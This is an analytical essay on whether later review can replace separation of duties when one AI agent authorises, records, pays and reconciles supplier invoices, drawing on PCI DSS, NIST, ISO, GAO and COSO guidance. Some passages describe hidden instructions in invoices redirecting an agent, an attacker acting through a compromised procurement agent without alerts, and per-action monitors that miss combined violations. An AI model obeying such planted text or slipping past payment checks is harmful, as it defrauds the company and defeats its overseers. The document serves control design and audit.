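However, the Green Book is stricter on timing than *AS 2201*, which has no general preference for preventive controls. GAO tells management to consider preventive controls first, because they are generally the most cost-efficient and are effective against fraud and improper payments. Management then considers detective controls, and may need both. GAO recognizes "rare situations" in which management finds that a preventive control would work better but cannot implement it. Management must then strengthen and speed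 up its detective controls.

Of the four frameworks, GAO's comes closest to prohibiting a federal agency with a payables agent from relying on later review alone. If the agency could have a person release payments, it should consider that before a supplier report. If it cannot, a weekly report may have to become a daily one. GAO qualifies the priority with "where appropriate", so an agency could still argue that later review suits small payments it can easily recover.

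### Documentation and approval

A business that uses a compensating control under PCI DSS must complete a six-item worksheet. The table shows how the payables company might fill it in if its accounting software gave every connected program full rights.

| Worksheet item | Possible entry for the payables agent |
|---|---|
| Constraints | The accounting software gives any connected program full rights, and the vendor offers no narrower login |
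| Definition of the compensating controls | The bank pays only accounts on a list that the controller keeps, and the controller checks a sample of paid invoices every week |
| Objective | Nobody should be able to invent a supplier and pay it. The bank's list meets this objective, and the weekly sample may catch false bills from real suppliers |
| Identified risk | One forged email or misread invoice format could affect many payments |
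| Validation | A colleague submitted an invoice from an invented supplier, and the bank refused to pay it |
| Maintenance | The controller reviews the bank's list every month, and a colleague repeats the test after any change to the agent |

The entry for the compensating controls shows that other restrictions are still possible despite the constraint. The accounting software cannot restrict the agent, but the bank can, so the company takes back part of one duty. In the PCAOB staff's storeroom example, a software block similarly supported the manager's spot-checks.

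The business fills in the worksheet, but according to Compass IT Compliance, a compensating control is valid only after a qualified assessor has reviewed it.

In a federal agency, the decision belongs to the authorising official, a senior person who accepts the risk of running the system. The agency records its reasons in the system's security plan, which this official or a representative approves. The payables agent's plan would therefore have to state that one account both creates and pays suppliers, and a named person would have to accept that.

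ISO 27001 requires a Statement of Applicability covering each of the standard's reference controls. The Art of Service's *ISO 27001:2022 5.3* explains that an organisation uses the statement to record whether it includes or excludes segregation of duties, why, and the implementation status. The risk owner, usually a manager in the organisation, accepts any remaining risk. A certification auditor later examines the statement. If the controller is the risk owner for payables, the same person would perform the review and accept its limits.

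GAO's Green Book has no form for documenting alternative controls, but it requires management to document its control activities in policies and procedures, and that would include the controller's review. It does not set out a separate approval for alternative controls, so the manager who chose to deploy the agent could also decide that the alternative control is good enough.

### Reviews, changes and missed checks

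PCI DSS assessors must re-evaluate every compensating control at each annual assessment, and the business must have a process for keeping it effective between assessments. NIST lets the organisation choose how often it reviews its security plan, but also requires it to update the plan when the system changes. Under ISO 27001, an organisation must repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes occur.

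GAO calls for periodic and ongoing review, and a timely check after a significant change in personnel, business processes or information technology. Giving payables to an agent is clearly such a change. Replacing the agent's model probably is too, because it changes the technology and, in effect, replaces the clerk. If the payables company switched models in March and relied only on its assessor's annual review in December, about $9 million of payments would be made under a control that nobody had reassessed since the switch.

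Under PCI DSS, a compensating control also cannot make up for a task the business should have performed in the past. It can only address a requirement now and in the future. Suppose the controller does not review the supplier list from July to September. Reading those months' lists in December might still uncover a false supplier, and the company should do it, but under this rule it would not make the control effective for those months. O'Connor and Bloomfield describe compensating controls as proactive, meaning the business knows about the constraint and plans for it.

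### What newer texts add for agents

NIST is the furthest along of these bodies in writing rules for agents, though it has not published any yet. It plans a series of overlays, each adapting the SP 800-53 controls to a particular kind of system. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that almost all organisations that commented on agent security this year, including Amazon and Microsoft, asked NIST to extend its existing frameworks, as the overlays would, rather than build a new one.

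On October 20, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), still described the overlays for single agents and groups of agents as proposed use cases. (A September executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) By then, NIST had released only a concept paper and an outline of the overlay for predictive AI. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes agents as systems that act with limited human supervision, but it does not mention separation of duties or substitutes for it.

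In its January outline for predictive AI, NIST (2026) schedules the agent overlay last in the series and hopes to finish the series in 2027. The outline applies least privilege (AC-6) to "non-human identities" such as AI agents, limiting them to the access their work requires. It does not list separation of duties (AC-5) or discuss compensating controls.

This omission does not exempt agents from AC-5. NIST calls the list incomplete and assumes that the organisation already has the moderate baseline in place, which includes AC-5. Least privilege does not replace separation of duties either. If the company defines the agent's job as the whole payables process, least privilege still allows the agent access to all four duties.

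AC-5 and the Green Book both describe separation between people, so their wording leaves open whether they cover agents. GAO wants to ensure that "no one individual" controls all key aspects of a transaction. It would be weak to argue that an agent is exempt because it is not an individual, since a person who changes the agent's instructions then controls every step of the payment. In its chapter on control activities, GAO tells management to evaluate the risks that AI software presents to the completeness, accuracy and validity of information. A footnote adds that management should control the risks from the data an AI system uses and from how the system processes it, but neither passage addresses segregation.

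*Control 2.8*, a practitioners' guide for financial firms updated in February 2026, covers this second kind of control, the power to build and change the agent. It requires four different people to create, review, approve and deploy each agent used across an enterprise. It cites several US financial rules, including OCC 2011-12, a bank supervisor's guidance from 2011, which it describes as separating the people who develop a model from those who validate it. These four roles concern the agent's development, so a firm could fill them all and still let the finished agent approve and pay the same invoice.

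The guide also includes a compensating control for software accounts. On Microsoft's platform, a program can log in under its own identity. That identity may not belong to the groups that carry the firm's role restrictions, so a rule that separates approvers from payers might not apply to it. The guide advises firms to document these identities separately, give them only the permissions they need, and review those permissions every quarter. The payables company would pay out $3 million between reviews.

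## The case that the existing fallback is adequate for AI agents

AI creates new risks but needs no new control principles, according to *COSO Releases Guidance on Generative AI*, the accounting firm Frazier & Deeter's summary of COSO's February 2026 guidance. On this view, the rules for compensating controls already cover an agent that holds incompatible duties.

The argument starts from paragraph .41 of *AS 2201*, under which a control counts if it sufficiently addresses the risk, whatever its label. The test applies to the control, regardless of whether a person or an agent does the work being checked. If a controller's weekly review of new suppliers would be adequate for a human clerk's work, an auditor who rejects it for an agent's work must identify something about the agent that makes the review less precise, badly designed or unreliable in operation.

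One can defend the existing test without assuming that agents are as trustworthy as clerks. An agent may need a more precise review than a clerk because its errors tend to repeat, and a company that cannot provide that review fails the test. One can also defend the test while accepting that review after payment is not always enough. Someone could therefore think the test is right and still expect most agents with all four duties to fail it.

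### What COSO leaves unchanged

The main text for this view is *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, Eulerich and colleagues, 2026). COSO commissioned this guidance from three academics, an audit specialist at Ernst & Young, and a finance director at Meta. Its definition of generative AI includes agents that plan and carry out multi-step tasks.

COSO's 2013 framework has five components, including risk assessment and monitoring. They describe what an organisation needs to meet its objectives reliably, and they do not prescribe any technology. Emett and colleagues therefore conclude that generative AI "doesn't change that foundation", although it changes the conditions in which companies apply the framework. Generative AI's output is probabilistic and can be wrong even when it sounds certain, so a company should treat it as a claim that needs checking. Models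 and prompts change often, so monitoring should be continuous or close to it. Automation can also spread a small error widely.

The amount of human checking should be proportionate to the risk. When choosing controls, a company should consider how much damage an error could do, how fast the harm could spread and how hard it would be to detect. Auditors already ask similar questions about the likelihood and size of a misstatement.

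Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* recommends treating COSO's guidance as an extension of its 2013 framework rather than as a rulebook. It advises companies to match review, approval and segregation of duties to the risk of each use. For example, a company could let an agent handle small refunds alone but require a person to approve large payments. KPMG expects companies to move gradually from heavy human involvement to more automated controls as their confidence in the models grows.

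### Relying on the agent's output

How much evidence a company needs to keep depends on whether it relies on the AI. Emett and colleagues define reliance as management depending on AI output as part of the evidence that a control over financial reporting is well designed or works. In their example of reliance, AI matches journal entries to supporting documents, and management approves the posting using only the AI's output. If the AI suggests matches, and the control's owner redoes all or a sample of them and documents the review, management is not relying on the AI.

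At the payables company, the agent reconciles the bank account every month. A controller who reads and signs the finished reconciliation relies on the agent, so the company needs to document the prompt, settings and model version, explain how it chose any sample, show how it resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to support the control. If the controller instead gets the statement directly from the bank and matches payments to invoices without using the agent's answers, the company may need less evidence about the agent.

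Non-reliance strengthens the case for the existing fallback because it restores some separation of duties. The agent still reconciles the account, but a second party independently reconciles part of it. Better records don't restore separation, because a company could document the agent's settings perfectly and still have only the agent's own reconciliation as evidence that its payments were correct. CalCPA, the California accountants' society, similarly advises auditors that an AI-generated exception report is not sufficient audit evidence by itself.

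However, the definition counts a control as non-reliance even if it covers only a sample of the agent's work. If the controller redoes 50 matches out of 1,000, the company still depends on the agent for the other 950.

### The auto-posting example

Emett and colleagues describe an agent that reconciles records and posts entries to the books. It posts automatically only if its confidence in a match exceeds a validated threshold and the item breaks no policy. Everything else goes to a queue, with enough context for a person to review it. Changing the threshold requires approval from more than one party and logged evidence. The company samples the results to check their accuracy and regularly monitors the model for changes in behaviour.

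To validate a threshold, a company might run the agent on 2,000 past items whose correct matches it already knows. Suppose 1,600 score above 95% and eight of those matches are wrong, an error rate of 0.5%. If the company accepts that rate and the agent handles 1,000 new items a month, the agent will post about 800 automatically, about four of them wrongly, and send the other 200 or so to a person.

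The table sorts the controls by whether they act before or after an entry reaches the books. The last control comes from the guidance's appendix on automated posting.

| Control | Type | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | Preventive | Keeps doubtful matches from posting automatically |
| Block on policy exceptions | Preventive | Holds items that break a rule, however confident the match |
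| Exception queue | Preventive | Lets a person decide before the entry posts |
| Multi-party approval of threshold changes | Preventive | Stops one person from loosening the threshold alone |
| Logged evidence of changes | Supports both types | Shows who approved a change and when |
| Sampling after a change | Detective | Finds wrong entries that the new threshold let through |
| Monitoring of model behaviour | Detective | Shows whether the agent has started to act differently |
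| Periodic manual re-performance | Detective | Finds wrong matches that the agent posted with high confidence |

The example only partly supports relying on later review, because the threshold and the queue leave the detective controls much less to catch than if the agent could post everything.

Manual re-performance of a modest sample can show that an agent has become worse, which is useful if its errors tend to repeat, but it is a poor way to find one false invoice. Suppose a colleague redoes a random 50 of the 800 automatic matches each month. If four of the 800 are wrong, the sample has only about a 23% chance of including at least one of them. If a model update raised the error rate to 5%, 40 matches would be wrong and the chance would be about 93%.

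The threshold would not catch Harbour Cleaning either, because the false invoice matches the payment. The company would need a policy exception for new suppliers, applied before the agent pays. The person who clears the exception would then be authorising the first payment to each new supplier, so the agent would no longer hold that whole duty.

Emett and colleagues also advise companies to separate the ability to configure an AI from the authority to approve or review its output. Otherwise, someone could lower the threshold from 95% to 60%, let false entries through and then approve the results. Even without dishonest intent, a company may gradually loosen the threshold and automate too much, a risk of automated posting that the guidance calls "threshold creep."

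For agents that coordinate whole workflows, the guidance recommends naming a person responsible for each process, simulating changes to how the agent routes work, and requiring several people to approve those changes. It also recommends testing whether the agent's decisions create conflicts between duties. In one example, an AI sends audit papers to a junior employee because of an incorrect expertise tag. The company then adds a preventive control by requiring a second check before the AI routes high-risk papers.

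The agent in the auto-posting example records and reconciles, which are already incompatible duties, but nothing in the example suggests that it can create suppliers or release payments. Applying the same controls to an agent with all four duties is an inference from COSO's guidance, not a COSO recommendation.

### Does COSO accept detective controls alone?

Emett and colleagues advise companies to design preventive, detective and corrective controls for significant risks, and nowhere endorse detective controls alone. In their case of a missed accrual, a month-end review caught the error, but the company still added an earlier alert.

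They also leave ordinary segregation of duties in ERP systems (the software many companies use for accounting and purchasing) to existing guidance, which they say remains necessary. So whether one agent may hold all the duties still has to be decided under the 2013 framework.

COSO accepts that segregation is sometimes "not practical, cost effective, or feasible" and tells management to use alternative controls in those cases. Its example uses only a detective control. A salesperson can change the price file, so staff unrelated to sales periodically review whether the salesperson changed any prices and under what circumstances. In COSO's illustrative tools for the framework, a company that cannot separate conflicting access rights likewise develops controls to log and monitor the conflicting activities.

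This is the best support in COSO's texts for relying on later review. The framework also accepts automated authorisation. In another example, software compares the unit cost on an invoice with the purchase order and approves the invoice for payment if the difference is within a set tolerance. The lack of a human approver therefore does not by itself make an agent's approval unacceptable.

Both examples are narrower than the case of the payables agent, though. The price-file review covers one extra power, and the reviewers have no connection with sales. The automatic approval depends on a purchase order and a fixed tolerance. If the agent could create the purchase order or change the tolerance, the comparison would provide little protection. COSO also warns that process risks are difficult to address fully and efficiently without controls over individual transactions, because most higher-level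 performance reviews happen after processing.

The reference to cost does help a company that could divide an agent's duties but would find it expensive. Suppose the agent pays 20,000 small invoices a year. Approving them all at two minutes each would take a person about 667 hours, and management could reasonably decide that this is not worth the expense. But if the company adds 300 suppliers a year and each takes ten minutes to check, a person could approve all the suppliers in 50 hours. Cost may justify letting the agent approve routine invoices, but not letting it control new suppliers.

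### The precedent of software bots

COSO has already applied its framework to software bots. On December 12, 2024, it released the guidance *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Robotic Process Automation* (Eulerich, Gruene and Wood, 2024). Robotic process automation uses bots to do repetitive, rule-based work, often through the same screens that employees use. Eulerich and Wood later helped write the 2026 guidance on generative AI.

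The bot guidance keeps the 2013 framework and adapts the controls. A company should check that its bots do not weaken or bypass important controls, test the bots regularly, and log their work so that an auditor can retrace and reproduce it. People who develop and test changes to a bot should not also be able to release them to the live system. Supporters of the existing fallback can argue that if bots did not require new principles, agents should not either.

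However, the guidance's rule on segregation concerns the people who change the bot, and it assumes the company already has strong controls elsewhere. So the guidance does not establish that one bot may authorise, record, pay and reconcile the same transactions.

Companies have also had trouble applying such controls. The consulting firm Protiviti says companies often combine several activities in one bot for efficiency, then discover that they have accidentally altered an existing control or created a segregation conflict. Eulerich and colleagues cite interview research in which many organisations, including Fortune 500 companies, reported difficulties with security, uncontrolled growth in the number of bots and the loss of knowledge about their own processes. Companies could have the same problems with agents, and Deloitte reports that only 21% of organisations have a mature governance model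 for autonomous agents.

A more basic objection is that agents, unlike bots, don't follow fixed rules. TSCPA's *Considering Recent COSO Guidance*, an article from a state society of accountants, accepts that the framework still applies but notes that its traditional application often relies on repeatable, traceable systems with defined logic. If a bot pays every invoice within 2% of the purchase order, it will treat an identical invoice the same way tomorrow, so an auditor can learn a lot by testing the rule once. An agent might approve an invoice today and reject the same one tomorrow, or approve a false invoice because of instructions hidden in its text.

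KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* adds that an agent focused on completing its task may rationalise another agent's inaccurate output, or unknowingly rely on it because checking it is not part of the task.

The best reply is that auditors accepted the fallback for offices where a clerk might misread an invoice, believe a forged email or work less carefully on some days than others, so it was never designed for workers who follow fixed rules. A clerk is therefore a closer precedent for an agent than a bot is. A reviewer can find a mistake by comparing a payment with its invoice, even if they can't predict when the worker will make one.

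Companies can also limit how much an agent's variability matters. *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function*, a September 2026 guide from the consultancy Uniqus, proposes using rules and reconciliations for anything calculable, and sufficiently precise independent review for work that needs judgement. For the payables agent, ordinary software could check that the invoice total is correct and the bank details match the supplier file, while a person reviews whether the company needed the service.

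This reply counters the claim that unpredictability alone makes a substitute control unacceptable. It gives weaker support for relying on later review alone, because several of these rules would have to act before payment, and they help only if the agent cannot change them. Uniqus adds that the company must have evidence that its limits work.

Auditors are still working out how much evidence to ask for. In October 2026, the American Institute of CPAs, one of COSO's five sponsors, published a practice aid on how the difference between AI and standard automation may affect an auditor's risk assessment. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the institute plans to add more detailed guidance on evaluating audit evidence when a company uses AI.

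### An owner with an agent

In a very small firm, replacing a person with an agent may increase the separation of duties. Suppose a bookkeeper did all the accounting and made the payments while the owner was busy with customers. The firm replaces the bookkeeper with an agent that enters invoices and prepares payments, but the owner has to approve and release the payments.

| Duty | Lone bookkeeper | Agent prepares, owner approves and pays | Agent does everything, owner reviews later |
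|---|---|---|---|
| Authorising | Bookkeeper | Owner | Agent |
| Recording | Bookkeeper | Agent | Agent |
| Paying | Bookkeeper | Owner | Agent |
| Reconciling | Bookkeeper | Agent | Agent |

The owner may also be a good reviewer. COSO notes that the leader of a small organisation often understands its operations, contracts and risks well enough to know what to expect in the accounting reports.

The argument depends on the owner keeping the power to approve and pay. If the agent does everything and the owner reads a report afterwards, the duties are as concentrated as they were with the bookkeeper. That review may still be an improvement, but the owner could have reviewed the bookkeeper's work the same way.

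Owners can also override controls. A bookkeeper told to record a family holiday as a business expense might refuse or report it, while an agent might follow the instruction. This matters more to a lender, a tax authority or a minority shareholder who relies on the accounts than to an owner worried about theft.

COSO also says that small firms using packaged software typically need fewer controls over program changes, because only the developer changes the program and the staff generally lack the skills to alter it. This reasoning is less reassuring for an agent, because an owner can change its instructions in plain English and the vendor can update the model. The firm may therefore need to retest the agent even when the accounting software has not changed.

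The small-firm argument is harder to apply to the company that pays out $12 million a year. If five employees used to divide its payables work, replacing them with one agent and a controller who reviews the results removes separation of duties that the company already had.

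## The case that later review cannot replace separation for AI agents

On the stricter view, a company that gives one agent incompatible duties should divide them again, however careful its later review is. It rests on four arguments: later review was accepted as a substitute as a concession to organisations with too few people to divide duties, agents act faster than reviewers can check their work, individually permitted actions can combine to cause harm, and one flaw in a model can affect every step of a process.

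Much of the written case comes from firms that sell advice on controls. Parts of it appear in KPMG's 2026 paper on agentic workflows in financial reporting and in Acciarri and Sullivan's (2026) article for PwC, *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*. These firms benefit if companies believe their existing controls have gaps, so the firms' evidence deserves scrutiny.

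Some support comes from bodies with no such services to sell. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and to prevent them from taking high-impact actions without a person's prior approval. Letting an agent send $12 million a year to suppliers it created itself would probably go against both recommendations.

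Alex Li argues that the Sarbanes-Oxley rules assume that humans design, operate and monitor controls, and that auditors can reconstruct the evidence. But neither Li nor the cyber agencies go as far as saying that later review cannot replace separation. Li proposes additions to COSO's framework to cover agents, and the cyber agencies still include monitoring as one layer of defence.

### A concession to small offices

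COSO and the PCAOB staff wrote their guidance on substitutes for segregated duties with understaffed companies in mind. In an office of two, separating approval from payment may mean hiring a third person. If a clerk costs $60,000 a year, few owners would hire one to prevent an occasional $4,800 fraud. A large company with a payables agent can separate the same duties by issuing a second login, and it already employs people who could take on one of the duties.

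The large company may also lack the familiarity with suppliers that made the concession reasonably safe. A controller at a company with 2,000 suppliers cannot know them all, as a small firm's owner can, so the same list of new names is a weaker control there.

Defenders of the fallback reply that a constraint can be technical or economic. KPMG's paper partly supports the technical argument. Vendors are building agents into accounting systems, and a company that switches one on may be unable to see or control how the vendor governs and secures the model. A SOC 1 report, the usual assurance report on a vendor's controls, may not cover the agent's risks either. COSO also accepts cost as a reason to use the fallback, and approving every small invoice by hand would be expensive.

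Supporters of separation can reply that the company could still divide the agent's permissions. Uniqus proposes that the agent processing invoices should be unable to change the supplier file, and that payment should need an independent authorisation that the agent cannot provide or change. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) points out in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that where several agents share the work, a company can set each one's tools and permissions separately.

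Developers have described systems that work this way. *AccountAgent* (2026) presents an AI accounting assistant whose access rules prevent any single role from both recording and approving a transaction. *L3M* (2026) describes software for running agents in which one agent can build a program but not run it, and another can run the program but not change it. These designs show that dividing duties is technically possible, but not that it is cheap to add to an old accounting system. If the software does not allow duties to be divided, the company can still restrict payments at the bank.

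This argument supports requiring a company that could divide the permissions to explain why it has not, as the payment-card and NIST rules already do. It does not show that later review fails, because a weekly list can expose false suppliers whether or not the company could have afforded another clerk.

### Agents that outpace their reviewers

Weekly and monthly reviews suit work done at a clerk's pace. Suppose a fraudster sends a false invoice on Monday morning and the agent pays it within minutes. The fraudster now knows the method works and can send fifty more by lunchtime, which the agent could also pay before Friday's review. A clerk might have paid only three or four by then, and might have become suspicious at the fifth.

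The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents' processes can outpace human monitoring, so that malicious behaviour and errors go unnoticed. KPMG adds that agents' speed and coordination can spread an error from one task to others. If an agent records a $1,200 invoice as $12,000, the payment, the cash forecast and the month's expenses may all be wrong by the evening, and the reviewer then has to correct all three.

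An agent's speed becomes dangerous when something else goes wrong, such as a surge of false invoices or the agent paying the same bill repeatedly. Speed alone does not increase the number of payments, because a company that receives 20,000 genuine invoices a year will receive the same number after it installs an agent.

Software can also review payments as fast as an agent makes them. Acciarri and Sullivan recommend moving from periodic testing to continuous monitoring, and EY combines limits on what an agent can do with continuous monitoring for unexpected behaviour. An alert a minute after the first payment to Harbour Cleaning could allow the company to stop the next fifty.

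Supporters of separation answer that an alert at two in the morning may go unanswered until somebody arrives at work. The company can avoid this delay by letting the monitoring software suspend the agent, but the software then acts as a preventive control on every payment after the first. Continuous monitoring therefore answers their argument best when it is partly preventive.

Speed also makes it hard for people to approve everything in advance. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale, and carefully approving every payment would be impractical for the same reason. The argument better supports prior approval of selected actions, such as adding a supplier, changing bank details or paying an unusually large sum.

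### Permitted actions that add up to harm

Acciarri and Sullivan describe a global technology company that runs agents in four business systems. An agent in Salesforce creates sales opportunities and writes quotes. When a deal closes, an agent in Oracle records the revenue. An agent in SAP buys any outside services needed to fulfil the contract, and one in Workday updates the sales staff's commission. The security team for each system approves its agent's permissions, no agent has conflicting access, and every access review passes.

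Nobody notices a problem for nine months, until internal auditors find 87 cases in which the commission exceeded the margin left after paying for outside services. A hypothetical deal shows how four ordinary entries could produce that result.

| System | Entry | Why it looks normal there |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | Sale of $100,000 | The customer agreed to the price |
| Oracle | Revenue of $100,000 | It matches the contract |
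| SAP | Outside services costing $92,000 | The contract requires them |
| Workday | Commission of $11,000 | The rate is correct for the salesperson's tier |

The margin is $8,000, so the company loses $3,000 on the deal. An exception report from any one system would not show the loss, because no system combines the revenue, cost and commission.

The article names no company, cites no investigation and gives no total for the losses, so it is best read as an illustration. It makes the failure easy to understand but is not evidence that such a failure has happened or of how often such failures occur.

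Even as an illustration, it gives mixed support to the strict view. The company had already separated access within each system, and the pattern was finally exposed by a detective control, a manual analysis of margins. A monthly comparison of commissions with margins might have revealed the first bad deals within weeks. Acciarri and Sullivan themselves recommend assessing segregation across the whole chain of agents and using shared identifiers to trace each transaction across systems.

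Critics of later review can argue that someone must think of a harmful combination before writing a report to find it. In the scenario, the margin analysis only "happened to look across the right data at the right time." But a person approving deals in advance would face much the same difficulty. The Oracle agent recorded revenue before the related costs were fully visible, so a manager approving the deal at closing might have seen a healthy profit. Withholding the commission until the costs arrived would have worked only if someone had foreseen the need.

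*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) strengthens this argument with a study of guards that check an agent's actions one at a time. In 22 of 60 runs of one live test, an agent broke a rule about what a user had agreed to disclose, although each action was permitted on its own. A guard that checked the actions together eliminated these violations. The paper also proves that a monitor can detect some violations only by comparing separate runs or raising false alarms.

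These results are evidence against narrow checks, whether they happen before or after the action. A manager who approves one payment at a time can miss a harmful pattern, just as a narrow exception report can. Comparing many runs may be easier afterwards, when a reviewer has all the records.

An outsider can also exploit a chain of trust between agents. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and other agents come to trust its output. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. Because the attacker acts through a trusted identity, the logs look legitimate and detection takes longer. This scenario is hypothetical too, but it supports separation more directly than PwC's, because the attacker could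 have done much less through an agent that couldn't approve payments.

### One flaw behind every step

KPMG argues that dividing duties between agents that share a model may protect a company less than dividing them between people. People's different perspectives act as natural checks, whereas a single flaw in a shared model can affect or bias all the agents at once.

Suppose a supplier sends a credit note reducing what the company owes by $3,000, and the model that all the company's agents run on mistakes it for a bill. The agent that enters invoices records a $3,000 debt. A second agent, asked to approve it, reads the same document and makes the same mistake. A third pays it, and a fourth confirms that the payment matches the books. The company has divided the duties among four agents without gaining an independent check.

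A company could also lose its independent checks without deciding to. In KPMG's example workflow, an agent called an orchestrator has other agents match invoices, research discrepancies and message vendors. KPMG advises management to ask whether the orchestrator is allowed to choose the model for each task. If it is, a company that set up one model to do the work and a different one to check it could end up with the same model doing both.

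Defenders of later review can point out that this argument supports independent review rather than early review. A controller who reads the credit note next week does not share the model's flaw, but a second agent that approves the bill before payment may well share it. Sampling also works best on errors that recur.

FEI Daily's *AI Is In Your Financial Processes. Are Your Internal Controls Ready?* recommends testing AI by its outcomes. The four methods in FEI's framework are human oversight, performance tests, validation with several models, and monitoring through data analytics. A company could use them before or after payment.

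Validation with several models helps only if the models make different errors. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) treats the auditor of an invoice-matching agent as nearly independent when the two share neither a vendor nor tools. This assumes that their errors would then be largely unrelated, which evidence on model errors could support or undermine.

The shared-flaw argument therefore weakens the case for replacing one agent with four copies of it, but does little to weaken the case for human review. It adds to the case against later review mainly because agents can repeat the same error at scale. By the time the controller finds the first misread credit note, the agents may have paid all the others that arrived that week.

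### What would satisfy the critics

Most people who make these arguments would let an agent handle routine payments if the company limits its power beforehand. At the payables company, a person would approve each new supplier and each change of bank details, and the agent's login could not edit the supplier file. The bank would refuse to pay more than, say, $60,000 in a day without a second person's consent, which would stop a run of false $4,800 invoices after the twelfth. Uniqus also recommends holding payments after a change of bank details until somebody has verified the change independently. KPMG recommends circuit-breakers, which halt an agent when something looks wrong, and IMDA gives payments above a set amount as an example of a step that needs human approval. The agent must be unable to change any of these limits.

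Detective controls still have a substantial role under this arrangement. *AI for ICFR*, by the audit firm Crowe, suggests that a person might review high-risk output before the company uses it, and that exception-based oversight might suit structured, lower-risk work. Uniqus would reconcile the number of invoices received with the number processed every day, and have someone independently repeat a sample of approvals to check whether reviewers had started agreeing with the agent automatically. Later review would cover small, recoverable payments and test whether the earlier controls still worked.

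This resembles the mix of controls in COSO's auto-posting example. The two sides disagree mainly about companies that could impose such limits but choose to rely on later review instead.

### The facts in dispute

Part of that disagreement concerns how much loss a company should tolerate, which evidence cannot settle. The rest depends on facts.

| Point in dispute | Later review is more likely to be adequate if | Separation is more likely to be necessary if |
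|---|---|---|
| Timing | Reviewers find bad payments while the company can still recover the money | The money has usually gone before anyone looks |
| Precision | Reviews catch small frauds, repeated errors and harmful combinations across systems | Reviews catch only large or obvious departures from what managers expect |
| Records | The logs are complete and the agent cannot alter them | The logs omit steps, or the agent can change what the reviewer sees |
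| Human reviewers | People keep questioning the agent's work after months of correct results | People start approving whatever the agent produces |
| AI reviewers | A second model makes different mistakes from the first | Models tend to make the same mistakes |
| Cost of separation | Dividing permissions is expensive or the vendor's software prevents it | The company can remove one permission at little cost |

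## Does detection come soon enough and catch enough?

A weekly review limits the damage only if an agent cannot do too much harm in a week. At the company that pays out $12 million a year, about $296,000 would go out if every payment went wrong for a week and the controller then needed two more days to stop the agent. That is just under the company's materiality threshold of $300,000.

A larger company may have less time to detect a problem before it becomes material. Suppose an agent makes 400 payments a day, seven days a week, averaging $2,500 each, for a total of $1 million a day. If the auditor has set materiality at $3 million, the agent pays out that amount in three days.

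### The exposure before anyone acts

The most that can go wrong before someone stops the agent is:

worst-case exposure = daily payments × (days between reviews + days to act)

With a weekly review and two days to act, that comes to $9 million, three times materiality. To keep it to $3 million, the review interval and response time must total no more than three days.

| Time between reviews | Time to act | Worst-case exposure |
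|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1 day | $91 million |
| 7 days | 2 days | $9 million |
| 7 days | None | $7 million |
| 2 days | 1 day | $3 million |
| 1 day | 2 days | $3 million |

Acting faster once a review finds a problem helps only up to a point, because exposure builds up between reviews. Under a weekly review, a controller who could suspend the agent immediately would still face $7 million of exposure. Emett and colleagues describe a legal team whose quarterly monitoring revealed that a vendor's update had made its AI worse at reading scanned contracts. The team restored the previous version within 24 hours, but by then the fault could have been present for up to three months.

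The formula assumes that the fault starts just after a review and makes every payment worthless. If the fault starts at a random point in the week, the average exposure is $5.5 million. Management would also have to choose the three-day limit itself, because *AS 2201* ties timeliness to the financial statements rather than to a number of days.

### Scattered errors and shared faults

Few faults cause errors in every payment. How quickly the reviewer must find a fault depends mostly on whether the errors are independent or share a cause.

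Suppose the agent gets 0.5% of payments completely wrong, in unrelated ways. Over nine days it makes 3,600 payments, so about 18 are wrong, costing $45,000. The table compares this with three faults that each have a single cause.

| Fault | Payments affected in nine days | Amount at risk in nine days | Time to reach $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors in 0.5% of payments | 18 | $45,000 | 600 days |
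| Every payment is 5% too high | 3,600 | $450,000 | 60 days |
| One fault sends 20% of payments to the wrong account | 720 | $1.8 million | 15 days |
| One fault sends every payment to the wrong account | 3,600 | $9 million | 3 days |

A weekly review is frequent enough for the independent errors, and a monthly one might be too. Weekly is also frequent enough for the 5% overpayment if the reviewer checks amounts against invoices. It is far too slow for a fault that misdirects every payment, though unpaid suppliers would probably call before the nine days were up.

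The comparison partly supports both sides of the dispute. The existing fallback has plenty of time to work if an agent's mistakes resemble a clerk's. But if one misreading can affect every payment, the company needs a faster review or a limit on what the agent can pay.

### What a sample catches

Nobody can carefully check 2,800 payments a week by hand, so a reviewer will usually take a sample. If a share p of payments is wrong, the chance that one randomly chosen payment is right is 1 − p. The chance that n of them are all right is (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore:

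1 − (1 − p)^n

If 0.5% of payments are wrong, a reviewer who samples 60 a week has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.995^60) of finding at least one error that week. Raising that chance to 95% would require a sample of about 598. At five minutes per payment, the weekly review would grow from five hours to about 50, which is more than a full-time job.

| Share of payments wrong | Chance that a sample of 60 includes an error | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
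|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 26% | 598 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 20% | More than 99.99% | 14 |

(The formula treats each choice as independent. With only 2,800 payments to choose from, the true chances are slightly higher.)

A fault that affects one payment in five is almost certain to appear even in a small sample. Random sampling therefore works best on the faults that can do the most damage, which is a point in favour of later review. However, sampling depends on the reviewer recognising an error on sight.

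However, a sample that finds some errors can still miss most of them. At an error rate of 0.5%, a week contains about 14 wrong payments, and a sample of 598 would include about three. The reviewer would learn that the agent makes mistakes and roughly how often, but the other 11 wrong payments would remain in the books until somebody looked for them.

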